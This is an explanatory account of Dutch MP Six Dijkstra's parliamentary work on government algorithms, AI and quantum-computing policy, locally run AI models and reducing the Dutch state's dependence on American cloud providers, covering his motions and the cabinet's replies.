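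In January Vermeer had asked how the tax office could do this without helping tax evaders. Kathmann agreed that it need not explain how to avoid detection, but insisted that people should at least know it had selected them. The motion is narrower, covering only selections that lead to a decision. If the agency in the example investigates someone, finds nothing wrong and closes the file, the motion doesn't clearly entitle that person to a letter. But someone the model wrongly selects year after year would have good reason to want one.

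Szabó left this motion to the House's judgment as well, and the House adopted it unanimously. The three months, counted from the vote, ended in the week the cabinet fell.

### The debate on emerging technologies

Two days after the January debate on algorithms, the committee discussed AI and quantum computers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that reportedly cost only $6 million to develop, and President Trump had announced a $500 billion plan for AI.

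Six Dijkstra feared that safety would suffer in a race between the United States and China, and that Europe could do too little to counterbalance them. Trump had withdrawn President Biden's executive order on AI, which Six Dijkstra called the last bit of American safety policy. OpenAI had recently announced o3, a model that he said could already beat most software developers. He thought it realistic that the next step would be AI that can improve AI. He said this offered many opportunities but that development was moving very fast, and he feared that people would not always be able to grasp the consequences unless safety became an international priority.

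Six Dijkstra's speeches on government algorithms were about the danger in how officials use fairly simple models on people. He did not say that advanced AI might escape human control or cause a catastrophe, so any claim that he was worried or sceptical about catastrophic risk would be guesswork.

Szabó agreed that AI models needed safety guarantees. He said the foreign ministry's international AI strategy, which he expected by mid-2025, would deal with the race and with safety policy.

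Six Dijkstra wanted a firmer answer on real-time face recognition in public places. The AI Act bans it with a few exceptions, but he saw growing support for it in the House. He asked Krul whether disorder at demonstrations was really a matter of national security. Krul agreed that the government should be cautious, but called face recognition a very powerful way to find offenders. Szabó first referred to the GDPR. When Six Dijkstra reminded him of the AI Act, Szabó confirmed the ban and gave searching for missing persons and preventing terrorist attacks as exceptions.

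Six Dijkstra then asked whether the cabinet would actively defend that limit. He said that he too found motorway blockades very irritating, but that they carried a maximum of two months in prison, while the AI Act referred to crimes punishable by at least four years. Szabó replied only that the government would follow the act.

Six Dijkstra had more success on quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. Szabó considered it too early to require quantum-safe encryption in government contracts, because manufacturers had not yet built the new standards into their products. Six Dijkstra proposed that suppliers with multi-year contracts should at least have to be able to add the standards later, since reopening all those contracts could be very expensive. Szabó said he would "absolutely" take this into account. He also promised to tell the House before the summer whether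 a study could compare how the Netherlands and other countries protect highly classified information, according to the Tweede Kamer's record.

### Running AI on the government's own computers

Six Dijkstra was wary of Chinese software, but he liked that users could run DeepSeek's model on their own computers without sending data to the company. More and more models allowed this, and he asked whether running them this way should become the rule for the whole government. Szabó said he would cover the matter in a revised position on generative AI, due by the end of March.

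Suppose a civil servant asks a chatbot to summarise a letter in which someone appeals against a benefits decision and describes an illness. With an ordinary online service, the letter goes to the provider's servers, and the government has to trust the provider not to keep it, train on it or lose it in a hack. With a local model, the government downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, so the letter stays there.

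Motion 1293 asked the government to run models locally by default, except where this was impossible or there were weighty reasons not to. It also asked the government to explore with local authorities how this could become the norm for them too.

The obvious objection to local models is cost. Large models need expensive chips and people to maintain them, which a small municipality may not have. Some of the best models are also available only as online services. Running a model locally does not make it safe either, because someone still has to protect the server and check the answers.

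Szabó said he would have to advise against the motion because the government did not yet have enough computing capacity. He would leave it to the House's judgment if he could interpret it to mean that the government would run AI locally when there were weighty reasons. Six Dijkstra answered that this interpretation reversed the motion, and that many small models could already run locally. Szabó said larger ones could not, so he could not promise that everything would run locally.

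The motion did not call for that, since it explicitly excluded impossible cases. Six Dijkstra and Szabó disagreed about whether ministries should need a good reason to use online services, as under the motion, or to avoid them, as under Szabó's reading. The Tweede Kamer's *Opkomende en toekomstige technologieën* shows that Six Dijkstra put the motion on hold, so the House did not vote on it with the others.

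His other motion that day, number 1294, asked the government to amend the decree that coordinates the ministries' organisation and information systems. This would let the interior minister set rules to make those systems less dependent on outsiders, and impose requirements on facilities that several ministries share. Martijn Buijsse of the VVD asked whether the rest of the cabinet had agreed to give one minister these powers, and Szabó said only that an answer had been prepared. Szabó left the motion to the House's judgment, with a vote planned for 4 March.

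## Dependence on foreign technology

In a June 2024 initiative memorandum, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann proposed a plan to make the Dutch state less dependent on Microsoft, Amazon and Google. He also submitted motions on social media, cryptography and American suppliers. The memorandum and motions all concerned digital autonomy, a state's ability to run and protect its digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers or governments.

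### How the state moved to American clouds

"The cloud" refers to IT services, such as data storage, that a supplier provides over the internet from its own computers. Customers pay a subscription instead of buying equipment and software. A municipality that wants to handle building permits online can rent bare servers and install everything itself, rent servers with an operating system already running, or subscribe to a finished permit application. The subscription is the least work, but it leaves the supplier in control of the application as well as the computers. The association of Dutch municipalities expected such subscriptions to make up 70% of municipalities' applications by 2025, according to Six Dijkstra and Kathmann's *Wolken aan de horizon* ("Clouds on the horizon", 2024).

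The two MPs argued that the dependence had resulted from many separate decisions, most of them defensible. American suppliers were cheap and easy to use, and public bodies facing budget cuts were glad to stop maintaining their own machines. In 2022 the cabinet allowed central government to use commercial clouds. By then the competition authority estimated Microsoft's share of the market at 40–45%, Amazon's at 30–35% and Google's at 5–10%.

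The government's example also influenced others. In July 2019 the justice minister wrote to the House about a plan to fix privacy problems in Microsoft's cloud. The letter did not mention dependence on a supplier. Eindhoven University of Technology cited it when moving its e-mail to Microsoft. Among Dutch universities, use of Microsoft for e-mail servers rose from a few per cent in 2018 to about 50% in 2022.

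The MPs were most alarmed that SIDN, the foundation that manages the .nl domain, planned to move its registration system to Amazon. They asked what the Netherlands could still run itself if it could not run .nl.

### What could go wrong

The CLOUD Act allows the United States to demand data from American providers, even if the servers are in Europe. A data centre in Amsterdam therefore offers little legal protection if its owner is based in Seattle. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann also pointed to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers intelligence gathering abroad.

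The cabinet agreed that unwanted access was possible. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), it cited a law firm's study for the National Cyber Security Centre that rated the chance of the United States obtaining Europeans' data under the CLOUD Act as low. That rating is more reassuring for ordinary citizens' data than for a ministry's negotiating position, which a foreign government has far more reason to want.

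The MPs also feared that the US government could use access to the cloud as leverage, and wrote that the Netherlands had no serious fallback if everything failed at once. In January 2025 the cabinet saw no concrete sign of this, but called the possible consequences very large. Five months later the VVD's Martijn Buijsse cited news reports that e-mail accounts at the International Criminal Court in The Hague had been shut off.

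Leaving a supplier is also hard. An agency may have spent years building its procedures around one company's products, and its files may not transfer completely to another's. Suppliers have often let customers upload data for free but charged them to take it out. The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, requires suppliers to remove such obstacles, but it doesn't guarantee that there is a European supplier to switch to.

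Six Dijkstra and Kathmann feared a downward spiral in which IT workers trained as Microsoft or Amazon specialists, fewer people knew how to build a cloud, and the state had to outsource still more.

### The proposals and the cabinet's reply

Their motto was "Dutch where possible, European where necessary", and their goal was a mature national cloud infrastructure by 2029. Economic affairs minister Dirk Beljaarts and state secretary Szabó responded for the cabinet on 17 January 2025.

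| Proposal | Cabinet's reply |
|---|---|
| State-run e-mail and chat services | A trial of open-source tools, including ones France and Germany use |
| At least 30% of central government's cloud storage and applications from Dutch or European suppliers by 2029 | No quota; ministries should choose case by case |
| A central overview of government applications | More central monitoring, but ministries stay responsible for their own systems |
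| Dutch or European clouds for critical and sensitive work | A study of a government cloud for services unsuited to a public one |
| Tenders that don't favour one supplier, and help for Dutch bidders | Criteria must already be neutral, and the law forbids a general preference for Dutch or European bidders |
| Responsibility for long-term autonomy with the government's chief information officer | The cabinet would consider it when revising the officer's powers |
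| Exit plans that allow a move within three months | Exit plans are essential, but each organisation should weigh the risks and costs itself |

The MPs also wanted the government to act as a "launching customer", promising to buy Dutch services that didn't exist yet. This could give companies a reason to build them. If no single company was large enough, several could work together in a "beehive", a model from the Clingendael Institute, a foreign policy think tank. The stricter purchasing rules would apply only once suitable services existed.

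The cabinet wrote that it would revise its cloud policy in response to current developments and the memorandum's suggestions. It expected the new policy to restrict the use of public clouds, which are commercial services whose equipment many customers share. The planned revision is the clearest documented effect of the memorandum, although the cabinet had already planned to evaluate the 2022 policy and revise it where necessary.

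It was less receptive to the quota, arguing that ministries should judge each case by its risks and that a fixed share did not fit that approach. Yet it conceded in the same letter that a choice could be harmless for one organisation but a problem for the country if most organisations made it, which was the memorandum's central point. A ministry that looks only at its own e-mail has no reason to count how many others use the same supplier, so case-by-case decisions need some limit on the total.

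The legal objection was stronger. EU law and an international procurement agreement bar the government from treating companies from the countries they cover less favourably than Dutch ones, except in some defence and security contracts. Two months later the MPs still described "Dutch where possible" as a condition of purchase, without explaining how it would fit these rules.

They also wanted to abolish the "Ministry of Microsoft", a nickname for the unit that negotiates terms with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The cabinet replied that the unit bought nothing itself and had won much better privacy terms, and that the Data Protection Authority had praised its work. The cabinet said the unit was also using its experience to build relations with European suppliers. It added that these suppliers did not automatically comply with EU law, and that a brief look at one large European company's terms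 had raised several concerns.

### Cost, quality and feasibility

The memorandum put the cost at about the current level, but stated that nobody had good figures for that level. The committee asked how the cost could then be known. The answer, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025), was that central purchasing would save money, competition would lower prices, American tariffs might make the existing services more expensive, and investment would pay for itself. The answer also acknowledged that local suppliers would probably cost more at first.

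These are reasons to hope for lower prices, but they are not an estimate. Central purchasing would also save money on American services. The complaint about the missing figures was still fair, since the House had unanimously asked for an annual overview of spending on large non-European technology companies and the cabinet no longer intended to provide one.

A brief KPMG study for the economic affairs ministry found that the large providers offered more innovative services, introduced them sooner and integrated them better. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann replied that the government used local suppliers too little for anyone to judge them well, and that many tasks did not need an enormous cloud. They wanted to start with internal communication and data storage. Five Dutch universities had recently begun using Nextcloud, a German open-source platform. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann also questioned whether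 buyers needed everything they asked for. Dutch and European suppliers scored lower on some of SIDN's criteria, but nobody had established which of those criteria were essential to the .nl system.

They were less convincing on security. When the committee asked whether American companies might have higher standards, they answered mainly that European suppliers fell under European law, which helps against foreign court orders but not against hackers. In the memorandum they had mentioned the Chinese group Storm-0558, which stole tens of thousands of government e-mails from Microsoft's cloud in 2023. That theft shows that a large provider can fail badly, but it isn't evidence that a small one would have done better.

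A supplier can store encrypted data that it can't read, but the authors argued that this might not prevent foreign access, because the supplier installs the encryption and American law could force it to undo the protection in secret. Encryption also can't keep a service running if the supplier stops providing it.

The 2029 deadline came from talks with Dutch cloud companies, which would profit from it and considered it a good balance between realism and urgency. The authors had not consulted the IT chiefs of agencies such as the Tax Administration before writing the memorandum, though by March 2025 they were arranging a meeting. They conceded that having any exit plan was a challenge for the government, and would accept a move that took longer than three months if an organisation explained why it needed the time.

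### The 30% motion

When the committee debated the memorandum on 2 June 2025, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann sat beside the ministers to defend it. Joris Thijssen spoke for GroenLinks-PvdA and Faith Bruyning for NSC.

Buijsse agreed that the government had been naive about the cloud, but opposed the 30% norm. He wanted to move the most sensitive data first and see where that led, perhaps to 50% or 70%. Marieke Koekkoek of Volt asked why the VVD accepted minimum shares for green steel but not for the cloud. Thijssen said the authors ultimately wanted 100%, while Buijsse kept to their figure of 30%, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2025). The memorandum's wording contributed to this confusion, because it included the 30% minimum but also called 2029 a hard deadline for phasing out non-Dutch providers, and said elsewhere that American companies could stay on the market.

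Buijsse's point about priorities was valid. If the government used 1,000 cloud services, it could meet the norm by moving 300 minor ones to European suppliers while keeping all its e-mail at Microsoft. The authors wanted to avoid this by starting with communication and storage, but the percentage alone doesn't require that order.

*Motie van de leden Thijssen en Bruyning* (2025) asked the government to adopt the 30% target and report on it every year. Szabó advised against the motion, but the House adopted it on 10 June. The cabinet had fallen the day after the debate. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) of 4 July, Szabó's successor, Eddie van Marum, set out how he would carry out the motion. In September Kathmann was still asking him what he was doing about the target.

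Another motion, *Motie van de leden Bruyning en Thijssen* (2025), called for the new cloud policy to keep sensitive government data off any cloud subject to far-reaching foreign intelligence laws. This may be easier to defend under procurement law than a preference for Dutch companies, because it is based on the risk to the data rather than the supplier's nationality.

### Alternatives to American and Chinese social media

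On 30 May 2024, shortly before the memorandum appeared, Six Dijkstra and Ceder (2024) argued in *Motie van de leden Six Dijkstra en Ceder* that public debate in Europe relied heavily on American and Chinese companies that profited from algorithms promoting outrage, polarisation and addiction. They added that foreign powers used the same algorithms to spread propaganda and that newcomers could hardly enter the market.

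New social networks struggle because people join the ones their friends already use. The motion proposed interoperability, which would let users of different platforms exchange messages, just as Gmail users can email Outlook users. A Dutch platform with 10,000 members would then be worth joining because its members could still message their friends on Instagram.

The two MPs asked the government to press in Brussels for quick and effective enforcement of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and for stricter rules if an evaluation supported them. The Digital Markets Act already required the largest messaging services to open up to competitors, but this duty did not cover social networks. The MPs also wanted transparent recommendation algorithms based on "public values". This request is harder to turn into law because someone has to decide which values count, and a government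 that decides this gains influence over what people read.

Six Dijkstra later joined Hanneke van der Werf of D66 in a motion asking for a study of legal minimum staffing for content moderation on large platforms. The government replied in March 2025.

### Keeping Dutch cryptography

A country that buys its encryption equipment abroad has to trust that the maker has not built in a backdoor. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold such equipment to governments, and read many of its customers' messages.

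On 11 December 2024 Six Dijkstra submitted a motion on the Dutch cryptography industry. Official documents showed that the government was not doing enough to get companies to work with it on protecting its most valuable secrets. He asked the government to ensure that the Netherlands could still produce its own cryptography, including "high-assurance" products, which have to withstand attacks by foreign states. He also asked for regular reports to the House on progress and threats, as far as secrecy allowed.

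Few customers need equipment for state secrets, so a company can't easily survive on the Dutch government's orders alone. The motion included no budget or guaranteed purchases. In July 2025 Van Marum sent the House a report by the research institute TNO on a new model of cooperation for the National Crypto Strategy. The report addressed the relationship between government and industry, an issue Six Dijkstra had raised, but this doesn't show that his motion prompted it.

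### Motion 1320 and a state secretary without power

In March 2025 the House adopted motions calling for a limited government cloud, and for risk analyses and exit plans for all services the government bought from big technology companies. It also agreed unanimously that the whole system behind .nl addresses should stay in the Netherlands. Kathmann had taken the lead on these motions. The House also adopted a motion by Six Dijkstra, number 1320, against the government depending directly on American parties. In July, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra listed it in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025) among the adopted motions they wanted the justice ministry to follow.

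The word "directly" matters because many Dutch cloud companies run their services on Amazon's or Microsoft's infrastructure. A ministry that bought from one of them would depend on Amazon or Microsoft only indirectly, but could still lose the service if the American company withdrew. In their answers on the memorandum, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann had therefore preferred suppliers that ran their whole service themselves.

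In April, Szabó sent the House a plan for dealing with the motions it had adopted against his advice in its debate on moving government IT abroad. In response to the call to stop unnecessary moves to American clouds, he said that the ministries decided for themselves. Six Dijkstra objected on 23 April that a motion addressed the whole cabinet, not one state secretary. He thought ministers too often used Article 44 of the constitution, under which each minister answers for their own ministry, as an excuse, and he asked for independent legal advice on how much room it left for shared responsibility. When Buijsse asked what should happen if the article left no room, Six Dijkstra said that the House could change the constitution, but only as a last resort, according to the Tweede Kamer's record.

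In July, the justice minister said on television that the Netherlands needed the American companies because "we have no European cloud companies". Six Dijkstra and Kathmann asked whether this was the cabinet's position and whether the ministry would buy more from European suppliers. They also asked what the cabinet thought of a European digital tax on American technology companies.

### The Digitalisation Strategy debate

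The Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, published in July 2025, was meant to make central government, provinces and municipalities work together on IT. Its first priority was the cloud. The committee discussed the strategy on 29 September, a month before the election.

Six Dijkstra called the strategy a good basis, though still "not at all concrete", and wanted the next House and cabinet to continue it. He asked what it would cost, how far the government cloud had progressed, and when MPs would get an overview of how the cabinet was carrying out their cloud motions. The government had begun working with suppliers outside the United States, including STACKIT of Germany, and he asked whether this counted as carrying out a motion by Thijssen and Bruyning for a unit to manage such suppliers.

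Six Dijkstra asked how the government would use GPT-NL, a language model under development in the Netherlands, and what it had done about his adopted motion on studying locally run models. He feared the debate was neglecting forms of AI other than language models, and asked about those too.

Kathmann was much harsher, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2025). She said the state secretary responsible for the plan had no authority, money or timetable, and she wanted a minister for digital affairs with a budget and the power to overrule other ministries. Six Dijkstra shared her concern about costs but praised the cabinet's investment plans. Both supported *Ons Digitaal Fundament* ("Our digital foundation"), a response to the strategy by a majority of the House's parties. It was longer than the strategy itself, and the VVD did not sign it. Buijsse pressed Kathmann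 on whether the government would get enough room to experiment with AI and make mistakes.

### Cloud policy after his departure

On 9 December 2025, four weeks after Six Dijkstra left the House, the economic affairs minister reported on several motions from the memorandum debate and on a promise to Buijsse to study what Dutch cloud companies needed (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). A briefing note by the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering had named the memorandum as an example of growing political attention to dependence in the cloud market. This supports the view that the memorandum's two authors helped put the subject on the agenda, along with the court of audit, Clingendael and, not least, President Trump.

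In February 2026 Willemijn Aerdts of D66 became Minister for the Digital Economy and Sovereignty in Rob Jetten's government. She is responsible for both the digital economy and digitalisation within government, which Beljaarts and Szabó had divided between them, and for the Digitalisation Strategy. The Government of the Netherlands lists reducing unwanted dependence on foreign players among her aims. Her position is close to Six Dijkstra's, but D66 had been demanding the same in his committee, so the similarity is not evidence of his influence.

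She has a coordinating role across government, as Szabó did, so she may face the same resistance from ministries that want to choose their own suppliers. The 30% target runs until 2029. To show whether the government is meeting it, she would need a complete count of the cloud services those ministries use.
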